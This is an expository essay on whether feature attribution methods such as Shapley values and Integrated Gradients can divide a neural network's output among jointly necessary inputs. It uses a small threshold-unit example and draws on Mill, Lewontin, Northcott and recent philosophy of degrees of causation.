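# Can feature attribution single out one cause among jointly necessary inputs?

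## The question and a two-input example

Feature attribution is a way of explaining one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number that represents its contribution. The inputs, called features, can be the pixels of a scan, the words of a review or the fields of an insurance form. If a model labels a picture "dog", an attribution gives some pixels large numbers and others small ones, and software usually displays the result as a coloured map of the picture.

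Attribution scores are easy to understand when each input adds something of its own, but harder when the output needed several inputs at once. Suppose the output would vanish without input A and would also vanish without input B. An old argument holds that saying A contributed two thirds of the output and B one third would have no basis in fact. Neural networks are a good place to examine that argument, since anyone with access to the model can rerun it on altered inputs as often as they like.

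### What a network computes and what an attribution reports

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers. It consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). A common nonlinear function returns the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the analyst has a definite function to explain.

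*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping that takes an input and a function and returns one number per feature. This very permissive definition leaves out the baseline, or reference, a second input that most methods need for comparison with the actual one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a baseline. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind what would have happened without it, and that a network needs some input to represent that absence. For object recognition, they propose an all-black image.

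The same paper describes several kinds of user. Developers look for faults in a network or extract rules from it for a simpler system. A doctor may want to see which part of a scan led a model to its recommendation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) adds models that use tabular data in medicine, insurance and finance, where somebody has to justify the decision afterwards.

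An attribution in this sense differs from a sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The multipliers are the sensitivities, and someone deciding where to put new money would use them, since an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. These amounts are the attributions, because they describe where the capital came from.

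### Spark and oxygen

A fire needs a spark and oxygen. If the reference is a situation with neither, the spark and oxygen are *jointly necessary* relative to that reference, meaning that replacing either one with its reference value prevents the fire. The definition has to specify a reference because replacing the spark with a lit cigarette would still produce a fire.

If, instead, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire, the fire is *overdetermined*. Removing only one of the two would not prevent it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) models both kinds of forest fire with the same two variables, lightning and match, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The fire equals min(lightning, match) when it needs both and max(lightning, match) when either is enough.

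The *joint effect*, or interaction, is the part of an output change that appears only when several inputs are present together. For two inputs one takes the total change from the reference and subtracts what each input brings about alone:

joint effect = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For the fire that needs both events, this comes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the joint effect is the whole fire. For the overdetermined fire, it comes to 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Either event alone produces the whole fire, so adding their separate effects counts the fire twice, and the joint effect subtracts the extra count.

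Oh computes the same kind of difference between one feature and all the others, averaged over many references, and finds it in ordinary models. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own and also a joint effect with the other features. The joint effect changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. In most real cases, some of the output comes from single inputs and some from combinations. The spark and the oxygen are the extreme case, in which all of it comes from the combination.

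### A unit with two inputs

The smallest network that shows the problem is a single unit with inputs a and b:

f(a, b) = max(0, 2a + b − 2)

The unit has weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −2. The actual input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). The unit gives the following outputs for the four combinations of these values.

| a | b | 2a + b − 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
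| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These outputs match those of the fire that needs both spark and oxygen. The inputs are jointly necessary, and their joint effect is 1, the entire output. Between the corners, though, the unit responds differently to its two inputs. Halving b, at (1, 0.5), reduces the output to 0.5, while halving a, at (0.5, 1), reduces it to 0. A reader may therefore see a as the bigger contributor, and some standard procedures also attribute more to a.

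Five common procedures give these attributions:

| Procedure | What it measures | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | Fall in output when that input alone goes to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeping only one input | Rise above the reference output when that input alone goes to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Slope of the output at (1, 1), multiplied by the input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
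| Shapley value | Marginal contribution, averaged over both orders of adding the inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Slope added up along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

All five procedures come from existing work. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) surveys methods that work by withholding inputs. Among the methods it covers, the image method Occlusion uses single removal, the one-variable models that statisticians use to select features use single inclusion, and the widely used SHAP software uses the Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues compare the two gradient procedures with other gradient methods.

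All five calculations are correct, but their results differ. Three procedures give the two inputs equal attributions, though the shared value is different in each case and is zero in one. The two gradient procedures give input a twice the attribution of input b. Requiring *completeness*, which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the reference output (here 1), rules out three of the five procedures. The remaining two are the Shapley value, which gives the inputs equal attributions, and Integrated Gradients, which favors a.

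The five procedures disagree because of the joint effect of a and b. Without the threshold, the function is simply 2a + b, and all five return (2, 1). Ancona and colleagues prove a similar general result for five methods, including removal, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The methods coincide when the model behaves linearly, and otherwise none of them correctly predicts the effect of removing every possible group of features. Their explanation is that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom. In the two-input unit, describing all four corners relative to the reference output takes three numbers: the effect of a alone (0), the effect of b alone (0) and their joint effect (1), but an attribution has only two. Removal assigns the full joint effect to each input, keeping only one input leaves it out, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

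*GRANITE* (2026) identifies the same source of conflict among methods in everyday use. PredDiff, a removal method, credits each feature in an interaction with the full effect of that interaction, while SHAP credits each with only part of it. Methods also give different results when features are correlated in the data, which is a separate problem.

Practitioners run into such conflicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the same work for the finding that 84% of users had met conflicting explanations of identical predictions. Neither number measures how often jointly necessary inputs caused the conflict, since correlated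 features and differing references also produce conflicts.

### What "singling out a cause" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the question itself, because someone who wants an attribution to single out a cause may be asking any of three things.

**Was the input a cause at all?** On the view that Bebb and Beebee call egalitarian in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, every event without which the effect would not have happened is equally one of its causes. The spark and the oxygen are therefore both causes, and so are a and b. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation formally, using equations like the two for the forest fire. Under every version of their definition, if the fire needs both the lightning and the match, each is a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) gives a rival account, in which the pair together is the actual cause. These accounts differ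 about what to count as a cause, but none favors one member of the pair over the other.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, notes that people readily ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution, and argues that causation does come in degrees. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* argues the opposite, based on cases where two reasonable measures of "more" rank the same contributions in opposite orders. Attribution numbers are answers to the question of how much each input contributed, so the dispute bears on them directly.

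**Which input should we name?** Bebb and Beebee retell a standard philosophical example in which forest rangers and scientists on Venus investigate the same forest fire, which depended equally on lightning and oxygen. On Earth, oxygen is ordinary and lightning is rare, while the reverse holds on Venus. The rangers would supposedly name the lightning as the cause, and the Venusians the oxygen. David Lewis, whom Bebb and Beebee quote, set such choices aside as "principles of invidious discrimination" and limited his own theory to what makes something one of the causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists selection, the difference between causes and mere background conditions, as a separate problem.

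In the two-input unit, both inputs were causes, or at least parts of one, and the five procedures assign them different shares. Which input to name may still have a definite answer once somebody states a purpose. An engineer who can set either input to 0 may pick whichever is cheaper to change, because both choices stop the output. An engineer who can only halve an input should name a, because halving b only halves the output. That recommendation follows from the function and the purpose, without assuming that a was responsible for two thirds of the output.

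### The charge of arbitrariness

The complaint against attribution is only that the function and the input do not determine the shares. An analyst who knows the unit's output for every a and b, and knows that the input was (1, 1), still cannot deduce that the attribution is (1/2, 1/2) rather than (2/3, 1/3). Knowing the reference does not help, since both attributions use (0, 0). Requiring completeness still allows every pair of the form (s, 1 − s). To get a value for s, the analyst has to add something more, such as an average over orders or a path from the reference to the input.

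Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each input. They write that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. Their running example is the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where both methods give each input one half if the reference is (0, 0). Examples in which the inputs play identical roles can hide this disagreement between methods, so the unit used here has unequal weights.

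Each procedure returns the same numbers every time and may have good reasons behind it. The charge is not that those numbers are random or miscalculated. *Interpreting output of Deep Nets*, a chapter of Princeton course notes on deep learning, reports that students wonder about the "seeming arbitrariness" of the Shapley value, and replies with a list of natural-looking conditions that no other rule satisfies. This reply succeeds if the conditions state what a share *is*, since the shares then existed before anyone calculated them. But if the conditions state how somebody would like the output to be divided, the numbers reflect that preference as well as the unit. A defender could also look for the missing fact inside the function, for instance in the weight of 2 on a, but would then have to explain why that weight should determine how credit is divided for an output that neither input produces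 alone.

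## Deciding whether a joint product can be divided among its inputs

The charge of arbitrariness is much older than neural networks. The French *Économistes*, and to some extent Adam Smith, believed that nature does more of the work in farming than in manufacturing. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill objected in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that when a product needs both labour and nature, it makes no sense to say how much of it comes from each. He compared the question to asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting, or whether five or six "contributes most to the production of thirty".

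Mill also traced the mistake to rent. Farmers pay rent for land, while manufacturers pay nothing for air or heat, so people inferred that land contributes more. But land has a price because its supply is limited and people can own it. If air were equally scarce and owned, manufacturers would pay rent for it too, although it would contribute no more to production than before.

Mill did not set his argument out in steps. One way of doing so is this:

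1. The product needed both inputs. Without either one, there would have been none of it.
2. So neither input would have produced any of it without the other.
3. An input's share of a product is the part it would have produced without the other.
4. So neither input has a share, although the two together produced everything.

With two inputs, step 2 follows directly from step 1, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that both inputs were necessary or that an input's share must be what it would have produced by itself. Philosophers who think one necessary cause can count for more than another deny the second claim.

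### Inputs that add up and inputs that combine

Many effects with several causes can be divided among them. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, Mill describes a body that one force drives north and another drives east. The body ends up exactly where it would have been if the two forces had acted one after the other. Mill calls this principle the composition of causes, and it holds whenever the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. The law for each force acting alone then also gives "the part due to that cause" when both act, so each force has a share in the sense of step 3.

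The principle can hold even when there is no visible change. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same, but in Mill's view the stream and the drain each have their full effect. With 10 litres a minute flowing in and 10 flowing out, the contributions are +10 and −10 litres a minute.

Mill observed that water shows none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Chemists have to run an experiment to find out what a new combination will do. Yet the weight of the water is the sum of the weights of the two gases, so whether contributions add up depends on which effect we mean.

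The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) drew a similar distinction using builders in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper. If two men lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin concluded that once causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of a single event, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

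Suppose the two bricklayers lay 300 and 200 bricks, and each would have laid as many without the other. The joint effect is then 500 − 300 − 200 + 0 = 0, so the division into 300 and 200 accounts for the whole wall. In the other case neither man builds anything alone, so the joint effect is 500 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 500, the whole wall. The volumes of brick and mortar are real quantities, but there is no reason to treat them as shares of the work. The same is true of the weights of 2 and 1 in the two-input unit.

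In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. This question has an answer because Newton's law gives the gravitational force that a mass produces, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force that a charge produces, and the two forces add, as in Mill's example. Height has no corresponding pair of laws, because neither genes nor an environment can produce height without the other. Sober concluded that "there is no such thing as the way science apportions causal responsibility", a claim that Northcott (2006) quotes and disputes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*.

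Sober still allows that the genes and the environment were both causes for a single plant or person. But determining how much each mattered involves other cases, real or hypothetical. As he put it, "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be." Northcott reads him as proposing that we compare an individual plant's height with the heights it would have reached as another strain or with another fertiliser.

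### Five times six

Mill's comparisons to scissors and multiplication differ. Both halves of a pair of scissors are necessary because one half does not cut like a pair. Whether five and six are both necessary to produce thirty depends on what replaces a missing number. If the replacement is 0, the product is 0 whichever number is missing, and the joint effect is the full 30.

But we could also replace a missing number with 1, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Then five alone gives 5, six alone gives 6, and with both missing the product is 1. The total change to explain is 29. Five alone adds 4, six alone adds 5, and the joint effect is 30 − 5 − 6 + 1 = 20. Each number now produces some of the change without the other, so part of the total can be divided between them.

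On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of five and six add, with no joint part. Because log 30 = log 5 + log 6, the entire change from 1 to 30 divides between them, with about 53% going to six.

Mill could fairly reply that he meant to compare having labour or land with having none. His first step is true for that comparison, but only relative to a reference and a way of measuring the output, both of which someone has to choose.

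### A share of variance is not a share of a plant

Biologists who accepted that they could not divide the height of one organism often divided the variation in a population instead. Lewontin describes this as the accepted way out of the difficulty in many sciences. The technique, analysis of variance, splits the average squared deviation from the population mean into parts associated with differences in genes, differences in environment and their interaction.

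Consider these invented heights of two strains of a plant in two soils:

| Height in cm | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 50 | 70 |
| Strain B | 50 | 110 |

A strain B plant in rich soil is 110 cm tall. It could belong to any of these three populations:

| Population | Variance | Share from strain | Share from soil | Share from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally | 600 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
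| Both strains equally, rich soil only | 400 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strain B only, both soils equally | 900 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plant is the same in every row, with the same genes, soil and history, but strain accounts for all the variance in one population and none in another. These shares cannot measure how much genes contributed to the plant's 110 cm, because that contribution, if there is one, does not change when other plants are added to or removed from the population.

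Lewontin's general complaint is that the results depend on which genotypes and environments happen to be common. He also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total. In the invented example, if a grower starts with all four combinations equally and switches entirely to strain B, the variance rises from 600 to 900, because strain B responds more strongly to the soil.

Lewontin allows one exception. In the additive case, where the strains differ in height by the same amount in every soil, the analysis does recover how height responds to each factor. He thought researchers assumed additivity far too readily.

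Even in the additive case, only differences between individuals can be divided among the inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains heritability, the genetic share of the variance, with two students who are 6′2″ and 4′2″ tall. If a clone of each student grew up in the other's environment and still reached the original's height, the two-foot difference would come from genes. That would not mean the taller student's 6′2″ came from genes alone, since that student could not have grown without food.

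Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, contrasts Lewontin's critique with Neven Sesardic's opposing view and suggests that the two use different concepts of genetic causation. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples do not clearly distinguish effects from measurable factors. These disputes concern populations, but Northcott reports wide agreement that, for a single organism, it makes no sense to give either genes or environment special credit.

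A data scientist can make the same substitution by accident. The share of variation in a model's outputs that is associated with one feature, such as an applicant's age, depends on which applicants are in the data set. Adding a thousand pensioners may change that share considerably, but it doesn't change the model's output for any one applicant or the calculation behind it.

### Efficacy as a contrast

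Northcott thinks that biologists gave up on the single case too soon. He defines the efficacy of a cause as the size of the effect with the cause, minus its size with the cause at some baseline level:

efficacy of C = E(C and W₁) − E(C₀ and W₀)

C₀ is the baseline, and W₁ and W₀ are the background conditions, which should stay the same except where changing C itself alters them. This is the logic of a controlled experiment. Northcott applies it to a fictional table of corn plants, with heights in centimetres:

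| Strain | SuperGro fertiliser | FastGro fertiliser | Green fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The plant of the Expensive strain that received SuperGro would have had no height without genetic input, so its genes have an efficacy of 145 cm. It would also have had no height in an environment where nothing grows (Northcott suggests interstellar space), so its environment has an efficacy of 145 cm too. But the Expensive strain has an efficacy of only 7.5 cm when compared with the average of the other two strains, while SuperGro has an efficacy of 45 cm when compared with the average of the other two fertilisers. On Northcott's account, the biologist who calls genes and environment inseparable and the farmer who cares more about fertiliser are both right, because they are considering different alternatives.

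Northcott defends assigning both genes and environment an efficacy of 145 cm for a plant 145 cm tall by pointing out that the two together also have an efficacy of 145 cm, so no efficacy exceeds the total effect. This is correct, but it means that efficacies are not shares of the height. Similarly, removing either input from the two-input unit reduces its output of 1 by 1. In *Comparing apples with oranges* (2005), Northcott suggests that comparing two necessary inputs is "trivial rather than meaningless", because each gets full credit. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the comparison is nonsense, but it doesn't divide the product between the inputs.

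The smaller efficacies, by contrast, add up to 52.5 cm, which is how much taller the plant is than the average of the four combinations that lack both the Expensive strain and SuperGro (92.5 cm). The table is additive, because one step up in strain adds 5 cm with any fertiliser, and one step up in fertiliser adds 30 cm with any strain. So the joint effect is 145 cm when the alternative is no genes and no environment, and zero when the alternative is a cheaper strain and a weaker fertiliser. In the second comparison, the extra 52.5 cm can be divided between strain and fertiliser, but the other 92.5 cm still can't be.

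The ranking can also change with the alternatives being compared. In a version of the example with whole fields, Northcott compares a new mix of strains that would add 2.5 cm to the average height with a new mix of fertilisers that would add 7.5 cm. With different mixes, the strains would add 5 cm and the fertilisers 3 cm. He accepts that there is no single answer to which factor matters more.

Averaging over every combination does not solve this problem. Northcott imagines a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain, whose yield is 4 units per plant. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. The farmer can afford only one improvement and should buy the new strain. In an analysis of variance, however, the old and new strains both average 5, so the analysis gives strain no effect of its own and ranks the greenhouse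 as the stronger factor. The comparison is distorted because the averages include the combination that the farmer cannot afford.

### Whether each factor earns what it produces

Economists have a numerical answer to the kind of question Mill dismissed. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of labour when the other inputs stay fixed. In competitive equilibrium, each unit of labour or capital earns the value of its marginal product. *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property* (Ellerman, 2025) collects passages in which economists and philosophers treat these earnings as what each input produced. The best known is Milton Friedman's principle, "To each what he and the instruments he owns produces."

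Marginal products need not be shares of the output. If output equals labour × capital, then 5 units of labour and 6 of capital produce 30, the number in Mill's example. One more unit of labour would add 6, and 5 units at 6 each come to 30. One more unit of capital would add 5, and 6 units at 5 each also come to 30. The total is 60, twice the output. It is twice the output for any quantities, because multiplying each input's quantity by its marginal product gives labour × capital.

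Economists often avoid the problem by assuming constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Euler's theorem then guarantees that marginal products times quantities add up to exactly the output. Suppose output is labour^(2/3) × capital^(1/3), with one unit of each. Output is 1, labour earns 2/3 and capital earns 1/3, the same numbers that Integrated Gradients gives for the two-input unit. These payments satisfy completeness, but neither input could have produced any output alone.

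Ellerman has three objections to the claim that each factor gets what it produces, which he calls the metaphor, the mistake and the miracle. The metaphor is to speak of machines as if they were responsible for output the way people are. A court does not divide responsibility for a murder between the killer and the gun, even though the killer needed a weapon. The mistake is to think that each factor owns a share of the output, when in law one party owns all of it and bears the cost of all the inputs. These two objections are about responsibility and property, so they have little bearing on pixels.

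The miracle is closer to the problem of attribution. Labour's marginal product is usually defined as the output that an extra unit of labour creates without using more of the other inputs. Ellerman argues that a firm which keeps its costs down would not expand in this way, because it would buy more of the other inputs to go with the labour. The extra labour then increases both output and the use of other inputs. Changing one feature of a model while holding the rest fixed involves a similar idealisation. The calculation is well defined, but where features normally vary together, it may rely on a combination of feature values that nobody would encounter.

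Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, criticises the claim that some workers contribute far more than others and deserve to be paid accordingly. Behrle defines a worker's marginal product as the difference between output with the worker and output without, assuming that nobody new takes the job and the firm rearranges everything else efficiently. Amartya Sen had objected that we cannot learn from such figures who "actually" produced what. Behrle agrees that a worker whose marginal product is one chair need not have built any particular chair. But the figure can still correctly measure the difference the worker made, and Behrle notes that on Northcott's view it measures the worker's importance as a partial cause.

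Behrle's own objection is that individual contributions leave out what workers can do only together. Suppose a hospital can perform ten operations a day if it has its surgeon and at least one of its two nurses. Without the surgeon there would be no operations, so the surgeon's marginal product is ten. Without one nurse there would still be ten, because the other would cover, so each nurse's marginal product is zero. Yet if both nurses were absent, the surgeon could not operate. The marginal products add up to exactly the hospital's output, rather than twice the output as with labour × capital, but none of it is credited to the nurses.

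### Which parts of a network's output divide

The two-input unit can produce mixed cases as well as purely joint ones. With the reference still at (0, 0) and the actual input at a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 2 × 2 + 3 − 2 = 5. Input a alone gives 2 and input b alone gives 1, so the joint effect is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2. This effect arises because the bias of −2 is included once in the combined output but twice in the sum of the separate outputs.

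Requiring each input to receive at least what it produces alone narrows the division of this 5 but doesn't settle it. Input a can get anything from 2 to 4, and b gets the rest. For the original input (1, 1), where neither input produces anything alone, the same requirement allows every split, from giving a the whole output to giving b the whole output. When the joint effect is zero, it allows exactly one division. It allows none for the overdetermined forest fire, because the lightning and the match would each have to receive credit for the whole fire.

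So Mill's argument, and with it the charge of arbitrariness, holds for the joint part of an output change but not for the additive part.

It would be wrong to infer that everything in a network is joint because the network needs all its inputs. A program cannot run a network with a value missing, so in one sense every output depends on every input. But the same is true of 2a + b, where the contributions simply add. The important question is whether the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. Suppose a slightly larger network computes

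g = max(0, 2a + b − 2) + 3c + d

With all four inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, the output is 5. Setting c to 0 lowers it by 3 whatever the other inputs are, and setting d to 0 lowers it by 1, so 3 units can be credited to c and 1 to d. The remaining unit is the joint product of a and b.

When the whole output depends on one input, we may still be able to compare the contributions of the others. Suppose two bricklayers rely on one person to mix their mortar. We cannot divide the wall between the mixer and the bricklayers, but we can count how many bricks each bricklayer laid. Similarly, in a network that computes m × (3c + d), setting m to 0 removes the whole output, but with m fixed at 1, raising c by 1 adds 3 to the output and raising d by 1 adds 1.

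The size of the joint part depends on which output the analyst explains, just as the weight of water is the sum of the weights of its hydrogen and oxygen but its other properties are not. Many classifiers add up a score and convert it into a probability. Suppose the score is −4 + 2a + 2b and the classifier converts it with the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). When a and b both go from 0 to 1, the score rises from −4 to 0, and each input contributes 2. The probability rises from 0.02 to 0.50, a total of 0.48. Either input alone would have raised it only to 0.12, a rise of 0.10, so about 0.28 of the total is joint. The analyst can divide the whole rise in the score between a and b, but less than half of the rise in the probability.

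## Deciding whether one necessary cause can count for more than another

Even if no part of a fire is due to the spark alone or to the oxygen alone, someone could still say that the spark was more of a cause. This claim ranks the two causes without dividing the fire between them, so Mill's argument does not refute it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a ranking makes sense.

The dispute is about whether one necessary cause can count for more than another in a single event. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, reject degrees of causation in such cases but find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the UK population. A feature attribution explains one output for one input, so the dispute applies to it.

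Demirtas, who defends degrees of causation, points out that "degree" has several meanings. Demirtas mainly defends the relative sense, in which one cause contributed more than another to the same effect. In the absolute sense, a cause had some amount of influence in its own right. Attribution software prints a number for each feature, which suggests the absolute sense, but readers use the numbers to rank the features.

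### Necessity and sufficiency

Most proposals measure how close a cause comes to being either necessary (how unlikely the effect would have been without it) or sufficient (how likely the effect was given that cause).

Baron and colleagues apply both to a forest fire that began when lightning hit a tree, while a careless smoker was also in the forest. Here is their example with invented probabilities:

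| Cause | Chance of no fire without it | Chance of a fire given it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1 | 0.001 |
| Lightning | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Oxygen scores higher on the first measure, because nothing burns without it, whereas the smoker might have started a fire without the lightning. Lightning scores much higher on the second, because forests always contain oxygen but seldom burn. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) report in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* that people in experiments also judge the lightning to be more of a cause, partly because oxygen is so common.

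Without the smoker, the lightning would have been strictly necessary too, and both causes would score 1 in the first column. Jointly necessary causes always tie, so we cannot rank them by how close each is to being necessary.

Lightning can still count for more than oxygen if we measure how close each comes to being sufficient for a fire, but only because oxygen is nearly always present when lightning strikes, while lightning is rare. If we instead assess each cause with the other absent, neither produces a fire, and they tie again at 0.

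In the two-input unit, removing one input measures its necessity relative to (0, 0), and keeping only that input measures its sufficiency relative to the same baseline. Both procedures again score a and b equally.

### Sartorio's puzzle

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2020) that nobody can resolve the conflict between the two measures. She first gives each some intuitive support, using cases that Demirtas retells.

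If a bird slows your bullet so that it can't kill by itself, and also dislodges a boulder, the bullet and the boulder may kill the victim together. You seem to have contributed less than if you had shot the victim dead on your own, because your bullet was further from being sufficient. If you are instead one of many shooters whose bullets arrive at the same moment, each enough to kill, you also seem to have contributed less than a lone shooter, but in this case because your bullet was far from necessary.

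The puzzle comes from comparing the two weakened cases with each other. In a simpler version, two assassins fire at the same moment. In one case either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other the victim would have survived either bullet alone. We can score one assassin's bullet in each case:

| Measure | Either bullet is enough | Both bullets are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: does removing this bullet prevent the death? | 0 | 1 |
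| Sufficiency: does this bullet alone cause the death? | 1 | 0 |

Sartorio wrote that she was "at a loss about what to say" on whether the assassin contributed more in the first case or the second, because each contribution is greater in a different sense.

The two bullets in each case are equal, so this version compares causes of different deaths. In a summary for Justice Everywhere, Sartorio gives an example with a single effect. A cook makes a bean dish with black beans and cilantro. Any other beans would have done, but no other herb could have replaced the cilantro. The beans contribute more if contribution is measured by closeness to sufficiency, and the cilantro contributes more if it is measured by closeness to necessity. Sartorio concludes that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more, all things considered, because in her view a cause either joins with other causes to bring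 about an effect or does not.

A small network can have the same conflict. Suppose it computes

h = 3 × max(x, y) + z

With all three inputs at 1 and a reference of zeros, the output is 4. Removing x leaves the output at 4, because y can replace it, while removing z lowers it to 3. But x alone produces 3, and z alone produces only 1. Someone who wants to drop a field from a form without affecting this output should therefore drop x rather than z, while someone who can keep only one field should keep x. Both recommendations are correct regardless of whether x or z was more of a cause.

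Demirtas replies that Sartorio gives up too early. Utilitarian and Kantian principles sometimes disagree about whether an act is right, but hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation also disagree about cases of overdetermination, yet philosophers still believe in causation. For example, a simple counterfactual theory implies that neither of two lethal bullets causes the death, because either one alone would have killed the victim. A theory that traces the transfer of energy implies that both bullets cause it.

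The comparison with ethics is limited, because a utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about an act think that at most one of them is right. In the network, it is true both that removing x changes nothing and that x alone produces 3. Anyone who says that one of these facts gives the degree of causation needs a further argument. Demirtas does not offer one, and explicitly defends the existence of degrees rather than any particular way of measuring them.

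### Necessary causes of different sizes

Demirtas also answers an objection about jointly necessary causes. Ten teenagers of different strengths push a boulder down a hill, which takes all ten of them. The objection is that none of them can be more of a cause than another, since each is necessary and none is sufficient.

In reply, Demirtas describes a tank that needs ten gallons of water. Suzy has seven gallons, Timmy has three, and nobody else has any. Both contributions are necessary and neither is sufficient, yet it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more.

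Suppose a pump starts when a tank reaches ten gallons, and Suzy adds seven gallons and Timmy adds three. Suzy's share of the water is seven tenths because amounts of water add up, as the bricks laid by different bricklayers do. But it doesn't follow that she is responsible for seven tenths of the pump's starting, since the pump would have stayed off if either contribution had been missing. Similarly, the weights in the two-input unit determine each input's share of the sum before the threshold, but not of the output.

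Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, tries to explain how causes can contribute unequally to an effect without each producing a separate part of it. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together. Alice may have contributed more because she has longer arms, though it would be odd to say that she surrounded the tree more than Bob did. Similarly, a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm can together cause a crash. Neither caused the crash or any part of it alone, but one may have contributed more to causing it. Kaiserman therefore rejects the premise in Mill's argument that an input's share must be what it would have produced without the other.

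To measure a contribution, Kaiserman asks how close each cause came to producing the effect by itself. For two causes C₁ and C₂ that together produced an effect E, the formula is:

contribution of C₁ = P(E | C₁) / [P(E | C₁) + P(E | C₂)]

P(E | C₁) is the probability of the effect given the first cause and the background facts the speaker takes for granted. If the chance of a crash was 0.3 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rainstorm, their contributions are 0.6 and 0.4. Kaiserman later replaces these probabilities with the chance of the effect when someone intervenes to bring about the cause. This prevents a cause from getting extra credit just because it tends to occur alongside other causes.

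The contributions always add up to 1 because the formula divides by their total. They also depend on which causes the speaker mentions. Kaiserman notes that the drunkenness contributes much less if we add the design of the tyres and the slope of the road to the list.

When an effect can be produced in several ways, the same cause can have several contributions. In Kaiserman's example, a committee votes unanimously for a motion not to replace old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, the other three members have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. The chair and any one other member were enough to pass it, and so were the three others together, so the motion would still have passed without any one vote. If each member had an even chance of voting for the motion, an ordinary member contributed about 0.42 to the injury when counted with the chair and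 1/3 when counted with the other two ordinary members.

Kaiserman's formula also works for the two-input unit, once somebody supplies probabilities. Let the effect be an output of at least 0.5. The contributions then depend on which values a and b usually take, assuming that the two vary independently:

| Usual values of the inputs | P(effect given a = 1) | P(effect given b = 1) | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
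|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 0 or 1 with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a is 1 in 10% of cases and b in 90%, otherwise 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
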